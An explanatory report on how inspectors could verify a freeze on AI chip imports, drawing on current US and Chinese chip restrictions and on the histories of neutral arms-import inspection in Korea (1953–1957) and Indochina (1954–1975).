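# Verifying compliance with freezes on AI chip imports through inspection

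## What an import freeze on AI chips is and what inspectors would have to establish

An import freeze on AI chips is a rule that no more AI chips may enter a country, sometimes with an exception for replacing failed ones. Governments could accept a freeze as part of an agreement to limit AI development, and each would then want to know whether the others were complying. As of December 2026, no international freeze on AI chips is in force. Freezes on other goods date back at least to the Korean armistice of 1953, which barred both sides from bringing in additional weapons and sent neutral inspectors to watch for them. Those inspectors could look and report, but they could not seize cargo or punish anyone. It is still unclear whether inspectors with such limited powers could tell if a country was complying with a freeze on chips.

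### The chips and the reasons for restricting them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train AI models (fit them to large amounts of data) or to run them afterwards. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100 and the H200. Most buyers get the chips already installed in servers, the rack-mounted computers that fill data centres. A common type of H200 server holds eight chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about US$900,000) for one of these servers, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That was about three times the price a year earlier.

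Governments restrict AI chips for different reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, described its rules in April 2024 as a way to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. China's government keeps many Nvidia products out because it does not want its technology firms to depend on an American supplier. Others worry about the technology itself. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue that companies racing one another may not take the time to develop safeguards, and that states might therefore agree to cap the size of data centres or training runs. Chips suit such an agreement because, unlike software, they have to be physically shipped across a border, where somebody can open the crate.

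### Three rules that can keep a chip out

When both sides have accepted a freeze, they can specify in the agreement which chips it covers, where foreign inspectors may go and how many failed chips the receiving country may replace.

An export control, under which the supplying state forbids or licenses sales abroad, does not need the receiving state's consent. The United States has applied such controls to AI chips since 2022. In January 2026 it began to judge applications to sell the H200 to China case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include that shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers and that an independent party must first test the chips in the United States. American officials can check their own exporters under American law, but following the chips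 further is harder. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that once a foreign company owns the chips, tracing them may be impractical unless that company's government cooperates.

A state can also ban imports itself, as China has done for some chips. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, citing the Financial Times, reported in May 2026 that Chinese customs had banned the RTX 5090D V2, a graphics card Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules. China has been less strict about the H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described an arrangement that lets in a limited number but requires each buyer to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. China's own customs officers apply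 the ban without foreign inspectors, and the government can relax it whenever it likes.

Both the American licence and the Chinese restriction apply to H200s, so anyone who counted few new H200s in mainland data centres in November 2026 could not have told which country's rule was keeping them out. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Yet about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong that month because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped its licensed shipments and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed the low sales to a lack of Chinese orders.

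The drafters of a freeze would also have to specify whether a chip stored in the Hong Kong warehouses has already entered China, because Hong Kong belongs to China but has its own customs border with the mainland.

Export controls and self-imposed bans exist today, but governments have not agreed on a freeze, and recent diplomacy has focused on other issues. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China announced eight results, including a dialogue on AI risks; The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) found no mention of export controls among them. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That month,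 the United States and nine partners also promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China is not a party to that declaration, so it binds only suppliers and their partners and gives nobody a right to inspect a Chinese data centre.

### Verification, enforcement and the path between them

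Verification means collecting, comparing and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with a rule. This is the standard definition, from a panel of government experts whose report the United Nations published as *Verification in all its aspects* (2007). Avellar and Grunewald want the judgement about compliance to be made with high confidence. Wasil and colleagues also want warning before an opponent gains any meaningful advantage, and they assume the opponent is actively hiding something.

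Enforcement is separate from inspection. It is the power to stop a shipment, seize it or punish the people behind it. An inspector without enforcement powers may only look, count and report. BIS has both powers, since it checks exports and can impose civil penalties on foreign firms. An international inspectorate would more likely have only the power to inspect, because states rarely let outsiders confiscate property on their soil.

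When inspectors find a discrepancy, such as a serial number that matches no record, they ask the site for an explanation and write down the answer. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the report on a data centre visit list the chips checked, the discrepancies, the explanations offered and a recommended next step. Under their scheme, the report goes to BIS, which can open an investigation and impose a penalty if it confirms a violation. Under an agreed freeze, the report would go instead to whatever body the parties had named, perhaps a joint commission or the UN Security Council. That body would decide whether a breach had occurred and how to respond, so a freeze can fail even if the inspectors do their work correctly.

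### Five conditions

For inspection of a freeze to work, five things have to be true.

1. Inspectors can recognise the goods. The agreement must first define them, and the boundary is awkward: AI developers also bought the RTX 5090D V2, which Nvidia meant for gamers and animators. Inspectors must then be able to tell a real chip from an imitation. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers carrying copied serial-number stickers.

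2. Inspectors cover every way in. The simplest arrangement is a fixed port of entry, a named harbour, airfield or railway station through which all covered goods must pass. Chips have no such gate at present. CNA reported that small quantities of H200s had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes.

3. Inspectors get access without warning. Any notice is time in which somebody can move equipment or dress up a room. Avellar and Grunewald use the same logic in a proposal that owners send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours: the deadline is too short for an owner to fetch a chip back easily from another country.

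4. Inspectors can report without a veto. If the inspected state, or a member of the team friendly to it, can block a finding or strike it from the record, the outside world learns only what that party allows.

5. Someone acts on the report. The body that receives it needs the authority to respond and enough agreement among its members to use that authority.

A weakness in one condition does not always undermine the others, and experts on verification differ on how much weakness is tolerable. Avellar and Grunewald hold that a check can be worth having even if a determined smuggler could beat it, so long as it makes smuggling costlier. The United Nations panel was more cautious. It warned that when states procure dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, attempts to break the rules may go undetected, or inspectors may detect the activity but be unable to confirm that it is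 illicit. AI chips are dual-use items. The disagreement is largely about quantity. An inspection regime that misses a few hundred chips a year but would detect 100,000 may satisfy a government that fears a large military programme, but it will not satisfy one that has promised its public a complete halt.

### What lies outside a freeze on imports

Even perfect inspection of imports would not cover domestic production. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling from 34 to 21 per cent, according to The Korea Times. Border inspections would miss any of those suppliers' chips that are made in China. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture as a way to evade checks on customs data. Their methods include inspections of chip factories, which would need the host country's approval.

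The other source is rented computing. A company can train a model on chips in another country without importing any. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this practice, known as remote access, as using the computing power of chips in another firm's data centre, typically by renting it. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, since the seller ships nothing to the customer. A new American rule has covered the practice since 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes its aim of stopping certain foreign actors from using American-based computing power to threaten US security. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered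 in China and certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 750 H100s or H200s, by a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already in place can also come under the rule if their use changes, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. To cover renting, an import freeze would need a similar clause and its own inspectors in third countries.

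### An invented shipment of 1,000 chips

Suppose a country has accepted a freeze with an exception for failed chips, and declared 100,000 AI chips on the day the freeze began. Some months later, a cloud company there buys 1,000 more H200s through a reseller abroad. They come in 125 servers of eight chips each, together worth about US$112 million at the October 2026 price in mainland China.

If the shipment passes through her post, a border inspector can count the 125 servers, open a few to check that each holds eight chips, and copy the serial numbers. These checks provide strong evidence that new chips have arrived. But she cannot switch the machines on, so she has to take the labels largely on trust, and she does not know where the lorries will go afterwards. If the reseller uses an airport with no inspector, her log for that day will be blank, just as it would be if the country were complying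 with the freeze.

At the buyer's site, a second inspector finds the servers running. He can test whether the chips are genuine, because a running AI chip can prove its identity with a built-in cryptographic key. But he can't tell whether a working H200 arrived before or after the freeze without the serial numbers of the original 100,000 chips. Inspections under an export control are easier in this respect, because the inspector goes to a known address to check whether particular chips are still there. Under a freeze, he is looking for chips that should not be in the country at all, and finding none in one building doesn't rule them out elsewhere.

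The third inspector checks invoices, air waybills, warehouse receipts and the customs records of both countries. She may notice that the reseller's country recorded 125 servers going out while the buyer's country recorded none coming in, a mismatch neither of her colleagues could see. But she has not examined any hardware, and Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low for effectiveness because companies can forge papers and hide behind complicated ownership.

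Together, the three accounts give the inspectors a case against the country, which replies that the chips are replacements. The inspectors can test this against failure rates. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. At that rate a stock of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips annually, fewer than half the number that arrived. One centre's experience is weak evidence for a whole country, and the government could plausibly reply that its machines are older or used more heavily. The inspectors record the count, the missing customs entry, the explanation and their doubts about it, and send the report to the commission that oversees the freeze. While the servers keep running, the commission's members may order the chips removed, ask for another visit, accept the explanation or fail to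 agree.

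## Korea, 1953 to 1957: neutral inspectors at ten ports of entry

The Korean War stopped on 27 July 1953 with an armistice between the United Nations Command, the American-led force that had fought for South Korea, and the armies of North Korea and China. Each side expected the other to rearm during the truce, so the negotiators froze military imports into the peninsula and asked officers from four countries that had not fought to check that both sides complied. The officers inspected for less than three years. In 1956 the UN Command ordered them out of the South, and in 1957 it stopped observing the freeze on weapons.

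Neutral inspectors were a compromise. The UN Command first wanted each side to inspect the other without restriction, according to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär 2023), an edition of Swiss diplomatic documents. The northern side refused, and on 3 December 1951 proposed neutral inspectors who would work only at named ports. The UN Command agreed but would not accept the Soviet Union as a neutral. In May 1952 the two sides settled on Sweden and Switzerland from the UN Command's list, and Poland and Czechoslovakia from the North's. A country only had to have kept its combat forces out of the war to count as neutral.

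### The import rules

Four paragraphs of *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) contained most of the relevant rules. Paragraph 13(c) barred both sides from reinforcing their troops but let each side rotate them man for man, with up to 35,000 arrivals a month, so long as its total arrivals never exceeded its total departures.

Paragraph 13(d) allowed each side to bring in combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition only to replace items that had been destroyed, damaged, worn out or used up. Replacements had to be "piece-for-piece of the same effectiveness and the same type". Each side also had to report every incoming shipment and state what had happened to the items being replaced. A freeze on AI chip imports that made an exception for replacing failed chips would need a rule much like this.

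The rule was hard to check. An inspector could compare a new tank with the wreck it replaced, but could not do this for ammunition that had already been fired. Inspectors could look closely enough to make sure that no reinforcements were coming in, but they had no right to examine secret designs, which might be what made a new aircraft more effective than the old one. Paragraph 13(d) also did not require either side to declare what it already had on the first day of the truce.

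Paragraph 43 named the ports of entry: Inchon, Taegu, Pusan, Kangnung and Kunsan in the South, and Sinuiju, Chongjin, Hungnam, Manpo and Sinanju in the North. All replacement weapons and rotating troops had to pass through them. Under paragraph 28, the senior officer of either side could also ask the neutral countries to send inspectors to the site of a reported violation outside the demilitarized zone, the four-kilometre strip between the two armies.

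The neutral countries supplied twenty inspection teams. Five were stationed at the southern ports, five at the northern ones, and ten mobile teams waited near the village of Panmunjom for requests under paragraph 28. Each team had at least four officers, half of them Swedish or Swiss and half Polish or Czechoslovak. A team could split into pairs, but each pair needed one officer from each group. The four delegations initially had nearly 800 people in total, most of them Poles and Czechoslovaks, who brought their own supply and communications staff.

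### From the railway platform to the commanders

Suppose an officer at Manpo doubted that a train carried only what the North Koreans had declared. His team would send a written report to the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC), which consisted of four senior officers, one from each neutral country. The NNSC had to pass a copy on at once, untranslated if necessary, to the Military Armistice Commission (MAC). The MAC had ten members, five from each side in the war, and no chairman. The NNSC then evaluated the report, and the MAC could not take final action until it received the evaluation. If the MAC decided that a violation had occurred, it informed the commanders of the two sides and tried to negotiate a settlement. Under paragraph 17, the commanders were responsible for enforcement.

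A report could stall at each stage. If the four officers on a team disagreed, any of them could write a separate report, but it counted as "information only". Nobody on the NNSC had a casting vote, so two members could hold up an evaluation and with it the MAC's decision. If the MAC received the evaluation, the UN Command's five officers and the northern side's five still had to agree on what it meant. The finding went last to the commanders whose forces it concerned.

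### Apples and scrap iron in the North

Teams went to the northern ports in August 1953 but could do very little there. Only Manpo and Sinuiju had any traffic. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes the routine, drawing on Swiss and Swedish participants. Inspectors had to announce a check two hours in advance and could check only the transports that the North Korean authorities had told them about. They never saw original documents. At Manpo they examined about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the declarations exactly.

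The record provided almost no evidence of compliance, because the authorities who wrote the declarations also decided which trains to declare, and they had two hours to prepare. The inspectors would have found a perfect match whether the authorities were keeping the armistice or bringing in weapons on a different line.

Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, visited Sinuiju on 12 November 1953. He went to the railway station with a party of about thirty, including interpreters and liaison officers, and saw many boxes of apples. At a second station he saw scrap on the platform and in open wagons. He asked whether the group could walk across the Yalu river bridge into China as tourists, but his hosts refused twice because it was a border. There had been no traffic at Sinanju since the armistice. At the NNSC's 37th meeting, the Swedish delegate said that the teams in the North had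 "seen and heard nothing".

The ports may have been quiet simply because the war had wrecked them. According to *Treatment of Non-Satellite Members of the Neutral Nations Inspection Team* (1953), a secret CIA report, mines were keeping steamers out of Chongjin harbour, and Sinuiju and Hungnam lay in ruins. The agency labelled its appraisal tentative. It also reported that the NNSC controlled one bridge over the Yalu, while others further down the river had no inspectors. The Swedes and Swiss told the agency's source that they felt their work was "purely symbolic".

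The UN Command believed that the weapons were bypassing the designated ports. TIME's *The End of 13D*, a 1957 American magazine report, described railway tracks that the North had built around the ports to bring in trainloads of new equipment. James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command whom Jonsson cites, also wrote of strong evidence that aircraft had entered through undesignated places. Both accounts come from the southern side, but Jonsson finds that scholars agree on the narrower point that nobody could carry out a real inspection in the North.

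### Fuller access in the South, until 1954

Inspectors at the southern ports had far more to check, because the UN Command was rotating large numbers of troops and replacing its equipment. A Swedish military history concluded that the southern side reported "quickly and probably fairly". But in November 1953 Grafström found the UN Command notoriously careless with its reports on combat material, and the Swedes and Swiss had trouble making sense of the figures. The two sides also followed different procedures for these reports, according to a May 1954 letter in the collection of the Swiss research centre Dodis (1954). The Swedish and Swiss members wanted the teams to be as free as possible to check everything that moved through a port.

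From April 1954, the UN Command imposed restrictions similar to those in the North. It stopped showing inspectors original documents and required them to apply before they could watch a troop rotation.

One reason was American concern, described in TIME's *The Mess in Korea*, that the Polish and Czechoslovak officers were collecting useful intelligence just by looking around southern docks and airfields, as they were entitled to do. The Swedes and Swiss, meanwhile, were learning almost nothing in the North. President Syngman Rhee's government in South Korea had never regarded the commission as neutral, and around New Year 1955 the South Korean chief of police advised the Poles and Czechoslovaks to leave because he could not guarantee their safety.

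By 1956, restrictions on inspection in the South worried even the neutrals the UN Command had nominated. Fritz Real, who headed the Swiss delegation that year, was unusually frank about the South in his final report, *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (2023). He wrote that security measures and the UN Command's habit of handing port operations to South Korean services had more or less stopped inspection, which he thought hardly compatible with the wording or purpose of the armistice. The UN Command offered helicopter flights over the ports in place of checks on the ground, but Real was willing to accept these only as an exception.

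Real also noticed that the Poles and Czechoslovaks insisted on physically inspecting every announced transport in the North, while teams in the South often checked only the paperwork, especially for small movements. He suspected that his colleagues were building a record to show that inspection was more effective in the North, so he told the Swiss officers there to accept paperwork as well. Ranking the two halves of Korea by the number of inspections in early 1956 would have given the wrong order for 1953, and might have been misleading for 1956 too.

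### Uiju airfield, October 1953

The mobile teams were meant to investigate cases that the port teams could not see. The NNSC rarely sent them out. It used only four of the ten before the end of 1953 and later cut their number to six. The most important case concerned the airfield at Uiju, in the north-western corner of North Korea.

In August 1953, the CIA (1953) studied a Chinese military message about a review in which 70 aircraft were to fly from Namsi airfield to Pyongyang and back, and judged that aircraft had probably entered the North since the armistice. According to a CIA (1953) bulletin of 16 September, radio traffic suggested that part of a unit equipped with MiG-15s, Soviet-built jet fighters, might have moved from Manchuria to Uiju.

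On 12 October, The Charlotte News (1953) reported the UN Command's public charge that the northern side had shipped in two crated combat aircraft. The Command had asked the NNSC for an urgent investigation. According to Jonsson, the Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how anyone could have managed such a transport and refused to send a team. They argued that a side could turn a mobile team away, although paragraph 28 contains no such right and the armistice obliged both sides to give inspectors all possible assistance. After several NNSC meetings, the two members complained of a formal mistake in the request, and the others had to check the original wording to prove them wrong.

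When the team finally reached Uiju, it inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area. It found no crates containing fighters. The Swiss member wanted to know whether the aircraft on the field had been there since the war or had arrived after the armistice. He asked the base commander for the flight log, but the commander immediately refused.

The Czechoslovaks proposed a joint report stating that the aircraft had already been at Uiju during the war, but Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it. According to Jonsson, the NNSC therefore sent no report to the MAC, even though the team had reached some conclusions together. A Swiss archive file, Dodis' *Dokumente Nr. 1-250 (1953–1955)*, lists a report dated 26 October, in which Mobile Team No. 4 found no evidence whatsoever of a violation at the airfield. The two accounts are compatible if only some of the officers supported that report,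 or if it never left the NNSC. Its date also means that the team finished within fourteen days of the request, which would be quick for many inspections but is long enough for aircraft to be flown away.

Both sides may have been right about the aircraft, but about different ones. The US Air Force's *Intelligence Roundup* recorded a sighting of 43 MiG-15s at Uiju that apparently took place on 19 July 1953, eight days before the armistice. According to a later CIA note, the North had brought in about 200 aircraft in crates before the truce, including 100 MiG-15s, and some more MiGs and ten Il-10 attack aircraft around August. The aircraft brought in before the truce were legal and the later ones were not, but an inspector on the runway could not tell them apart. The log might have helped, but a list of every aircraft in the North on 27 July 1953 would have helped more. The inspectors in the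 invented chip case needed the serial numbers of the original 100,000 chips for the same reason.

The UN Command was less careful in public. In February 1955 its senior delegate, Major-General Leslie Carter, told the MAC that radar had followed attacking MiGs from take-off to landing at a base in North Korea, according to Papers Past's *Communists Charged With Korea Truce Breach*. He argued that this proved a violation because there had been no MiGs in the North when the two sides signed the armistice. American intelligence records contradict that last claim, and radar could show where the jets were based in 1955 but not when they had arrived.

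The aircraft numbers are stronger evidence against the North. By the spring of 1957, according to TIME, it had more than 500 jet fighters, well over twice the total of all aircraft that the CIA thought it had received before the armistice. Yet according to the CIA note, the northern side had never reported any aircraft arriving to the NNSC. All these figures are American, but unless they are badly wrong, the North had broken paragraph 13(d) on a large scale.

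The commission's even split could also frustrate a complaint from the North. In August 1953 the northern side asked for an investigation of three prisoner-of-war camps in the South, where it said the UN Command had obstructed a North Korean Red Cross delegation. The members again disagreed, the two halves of the commission wrote separate accounts, and the MAC received no joint report.

### How the inspections ended

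Sweden and Switzerland were the first to seek an end to their role in the commission. On 14 April 1954 their envoys called on the American government, and the State Department summarised the visits in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1954). The Swedes had joined on the understanding that a political conference on Korea would soon end their task. They said that the commission could not ensure that the two sides kept to the limits on military strength, and that they might have to reconsider taking part. The Swiss asked both sides to consider ending the commission's work. The conference opened in Geneva that month but failed to settle Korea. It also dealt with Indochina, where a similar inspection system began work the same year.

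Zala and colleagues explain that Switzerland would not simply leave the NNSC because Washington and Seoul also wanted it gone, so a Swiss withdrawal would have looked like a favour to one side. In April 1955 Sweden proposed, with Swiss support, abolishing the port teams and turning the commission into an office that analysed reports. Poland and Czechoslovakia insisted that any cuts respect the armistice. In September the commission reduced the ten port teams to six. Stucki, who headed the Swiss delegation for part of that year, concluded in *Bericht von Minister Carl Stucki über seine Tätigkeit* (1956) that the NNSC could do no useful work worth mentioning.

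The American military wanted to go much further. In early 1955 the UN commander recommended dissolving the NNSC and cancelling the limits in 13(c) and 13(d), by unilateral declaration if necessary. The Department of the Army (1955) replied by telegram on 5 February that the Defense Department fully supported him. The State Department objected on political and legal grounds, since the United States had signed the armistice on behalf of the United Nations after consulting fifteen other governments. Jonsson attributes the objection to the Defense Department, but the telegram attributes it to the State Department. Washington also asked the commander for a documented case on the North's violations "in form which can be made public", because eighteen months of neutral inspection had not produced one.

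South Korean pressure grew over the following winter. Von Graffenried (1956), in *Bericht über die Tätigkeit der Schweizerdelegation in der Neutralen Überwachungskommission*, described Seoul's repeated calls to abolish the commission and fierce attacks on its Polish and Czechoslovak members.

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command's senior representative, General Robert Gard, announced that the Command was suspending all the provisions that governed the NNSC's work in the South. He blamed the North's violations and the conduct of the Polish and Czechoslovak officers. He said the North had filed 162 reports on combat material, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the UN Command had filed 1,969 over the same period. He also said the UN Command had cooperated fully with the inspectors, but did not mention the restrictions it had imposed since 1954.

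The NNSC tried and failed to arrange a withdrawal that both sides could accept. On the evening of 8 June, Gard informed it by letter that the suspension would take effect the next day. The members met after midnight and agreed unanimously to recall every remaining team, from Inchon, Pusan and Kunsan in the South and from Sinuiju, Manpo and Sinanju in the North. From then on, the NNSC could only process the figures each side sent, without inspectors' counts to check them against.

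Real gives several reasons for the decision. The American military was worried about the North's rearmament, although expelling the inspectors did not change that. The South Korean government was threatening new demonstrations against the teams, and the Americans were disappointed by the slow progress of Swedish and Swiss diplomacy. Real also observes that most of the incidents Gard cited took place before the summer of 1955. The South Korean scholar Kim Bo-Young, cited by Jonsson, sees the suspension as preparation for bringing in new weapons, including nuclear-capable missiles.

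For another year the UN Command said it was still observing 13(d). On 21 June 1957, Major General Homer Litzenberg told the northern delegation at Panmunjom that his side no longer felt bound by it. The Command promised to return to the limits once the military balance was restored and the North had shown it intended to comply. It also stopped reporting its weapons shipments to the NNSC. TIME reported that F-100 jet fighters, which could deliver tactical atomic bombs, would start moving into South Korea that week, followed by modern infantry weapons. The Command would not yet receive atomic rockets or guided missiles.

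Both sides had broken the armistice by then. The North had blocked inspections from the first month and, on the evidence above, built up an air force without declaring it. The UN Command had restricted inspectors in the South, and Jonsson argues that its 1956 suspension was itself a violation, because the armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement. Each side had also moved combat soldiers into the demilitarized zone, wearing armbands that identified them as police. Jonsson concludes that both sides violated the agreement, above all by rearming. Real was more cautious about whether the suspension was legal, and thought the NNSC had neither the authority nor the evidence to decide whether the UN Command's reasons were valid.

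### Would enforcement powers have saved the commission?

The inspectors' inability to stop or punish anyone does not seem enough to explain the collapse. Grafström did write in 1953 that the NNSC could not prevent a party from importing or exporting weapons if it wished to. But he also thought that effective control would need at least a hundred or so inspection sites on both sides instead of five, and adding sites would not have given inspectors the power to seize weapons.

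Even with the power to confiscate cargo, the officers at Sinuiju could have seized only apples and scrap iron in November 1953. If the UN Command was right, the weapons were crossing by other bridges and, later, on new railway lines, so the inspectors could have found them only with wider coverage.

Even with the power to impound illegal aircraft, the team at Uiju would have had to work out which ones were illegal without a log or an opening inventory. It would also have arrived no sooner. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed its departure when it could only take notes, and they would hardly have been more willing to send a team that could seize fighters. The commission was split two against two, so either side could block the use of any power it was given. Real later regretted that the Swiss had not formally proposed stronger supervision rules early on, as paragraph 49 allowed, even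 though the proposal would have had little chance of success.

Poor access appears to have been only partly an enforcement problem. The armistice already obliged both sides to assist the inspectors, so the base commander breached it when he refused to show his log. The North faced no penalty for this, and the threat of one might have changed his mind. But the UN Command showed inspectors original documents until the spring of 1954 without any threat of punishment, and it stopped after the North had refused to do the same. Access seems to have depended on each side seeing that the other was giving it too, and the North never gave enough for that to work.

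Force was also available in Korea, because Paragraph 17 left enforcement to two commanders with large armies. But the UN Command lacked an agreed finding that it could show to its allies, which is why Washington was asking for a publishable case in 1955. Fred Charles Iklé, an American scholar quoted by Jonsson, wrote that the Americans came to see the commission as "worse than useless", because it could do nothing about the North's rearmament but held back the American response to it. That complaint is partly about reporting, since a commission able to confirm the violations would have made a response easier to justify.

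Enforcement mattered most in the two decisions that ended the system, because the UN Command announced both of them to the other side. In 1956 it said that it was ending inspections in the South, and in 1957 that it would bring in new weapons. Better access and a hundred more inspection sites would have made no difference. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) could not agree on a comment in 1957, because Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted it to condemn the decision, while Sweden and Switzerland replied that the question lay outside its mandate. Only a power strong enough to restrain the United States could have kept paragraph 13(d), the armistice's restriction on new weapons, in force, and no plausible inspectorate would have had such a power behind it.

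### The commission after the inspections

Jonsson thinks the NNSC nevertheless helped keep the peace. Once it no longer hindered rearmament, the South wanted it to stay, as the North had all along. Colonel Tore Wigforss, who served with the Swedish delegation in 1957, thought an aggressor would hesitate if neutral officers were stationed where a new war would first break out. His successor reported that North Korean and Chinese officers had privately called the commission the only obstacle to another war. The UN Command held a similar view but credited only the Swedes and Swiss.

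The evidence for this is thin. Much of it is what the two sides told Swedish officers about the value of the officers' own mission, and both sides had other reasons not to fight, including the defence treaty the United States and South Korea signed in October 1953. Still, neither side tried to close the commission after 1957, and for decades both kept sending it reports on troop movements that it could not check. North Korea forced out the Czechoslovak delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995. Poland never gave up its seat, and in April 2026 its representatives met their Swedish and Swiss colleagues in Warsaw for the annual consultations described in the NNSC's *2026 Joint Statement by Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission Member States* (2026).

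## Indochina, 1954 to 1975: the same design under two further commissions

On 20 July 1954 France and the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement fighting for Vietnam's independence, agreed to a ceasefire at Geneva. It divided Vietnam near the 17th parallel until elections planned for 1956, which never took place, and froze arms imports into both halves. The import rules closely resembled the Korean ones, with named points of entry and piece-for-piece replacement. The supervision differed from Korea's in that India, a non-aligned country, chaired the commission, mobile teams had a standing right to patrol the frontiers, and most decisions needed only a majority.

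### Fourteen points of entry and the gaps between them

The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954, full text in "The World and Japan" Database) barred troop reinforcements in Article 16 but let each side rotate up to 15,500 men a quarter, man for man. Article 17 barred arms, munitions and other war material, except for piece-for-piece replacements of the same type and "with similar characteristics". It also banned unassembled parts, so neither side could import a weapon in pieces and build it later. Articles 18 and 19 prohibited new military bases, foreign bases and military alliances.

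Article 20 named seven points of entry in the north and seven in the south. Old equipment also had to leave through these points, which gave inspectors a chance to see both the outgoing item and its replacement. Each side had to announce arrivals two days ahead. As in Korea, it also had to account for the items it was replacing, but the import articles did not require an opening inventory.

The International Commission for Supervision and Control (ICSC), made up of India, Canada and Poland, stationed a team of six at each of the fourteen points, two from each country. Smaller mobile teams were to cover the gaps. Under Article 35 they could move freely along the land and sea frontiers and the line between the two zones, ask for documents and summon witnesses. They needed the local command's consent only to go beyond those areas. The commission could also open an investigation on its own initiative.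 On paper, these powers were much stronger than those of the inspectors in Korea.

Both North and South Vietnam imported weapons by keeping inspectors out of ports and airfields when illicit cargo arrived, according to the Government of Canada's history of the mission, *International Commission for Supervision and Control*. The mobile teams never worked as intended. Canadian naval officers patrolled the coast in boats that the two governments supplied, and rarely saw anything resembling an arms shipment. The history calls the effort to keep out military equipment "a complete failure" and says that the teams' inspections never found anything.

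The fixed teams also needed unanimity before acting, although the Geneva text contains no such rule for them. By the time all three countries' officers agreed to inspect a ship, any embarrassing activity was usually over. Whatever the voting rule at headquarters, one country's officers could therefore still hold up an inspection at the port, just as a veto had delayed the team to Uiju airfield in Korea.

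As in North Korea, an empty inspection record was weak evidence of compliance, but the refusals were informative. If a government closes a port mainly when it has something to hide, the dates of the closures show roughly when shipments arrived, though not what they contained or how much.

A refusal could last for months. In *We Open the File*, North Vietnam's General Vo Nguyen Giap quotes the commission's Fourth Interim Report, which covers April to August 1955. Mobile Team 61, bound for Tam Ky in the South, was recalled 97 days after the commission requested consent, "unable to make any investigation". Giap lists ten more teams that the South would not admit after mid-1956. He was a party to the dispute and picked only southern cases, which concerned reprisals against former Viet Minh supporters rather than weapons. Still, a 97-day delay would have harmed an inspection of a cargo ship far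 more than an investigation of a killing.

*Supervising a Peace that Never Was* (Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert, 2023), a collection of Canadian diplomats' recollections, reports that inspectors had similar trouble in the North, where the authorities showed them only what they wanted seen. The legal position in the South was also awkward, because France had signed the agreement and then left, and the government that took over had never accepted it.

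The commission did some useful work in its first year, overseeing prisoner exchanges, the French withdrawal and the handover of Hanoi and Haiphong while an estimated 800,000 civilians moved south. Lansdowne and colleagues attribute this to the two sides' interests, since France and the Viet Minh both wanted the French to leave. The inspectors had no more power to enforce these arrangements than to enforce the arms freeze, which they were supervising at the same time.

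### What a majority could publish

Under Article 41 the commission adopted its recommendations by majority vote, and the Indian chairman had the deciding vote if opinion was divided. Article 42 required unanimity in two kinds of case that might restart the war: a refusal to move troops as agreed, and a violation of the other side's territory, waters or airspace by armed forces. Lansdowne and colleagues say all major decisions required unanimity, which is broader than the text. If the commission split in an Article 42 case, it still had to send a majority report and one or more minority reports to the members of the Geneva Conference.

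The rule mattered most in 1962, when Canada and India signed a special report on 2 June over Poland's dissent. They found that North Vietnam had sent armed and unarmed personnel, weapons and other supplies into the South for attacks on the government there, and that American military assistance to the South amounted to a de facto alliance, which Article 19 prohibited. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, from the US State Department's published records, the report came with letters of protest to both Saigon and Hanoi about blocked inspections for war material, the Polish dissent and an Indian rebuttal. The commission in Korea had never managed to make a comparable finding against either side.

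If the Canadian history is right that searches at the fourteen ports found nothing, those searches cannot have contributed much to the finding. Lansdowne and colleagues note that infiltration from the North had worried the Canadians since 1954 but was difficult to prove. The finding took eight years, which is a long delay when verifying an import ban.

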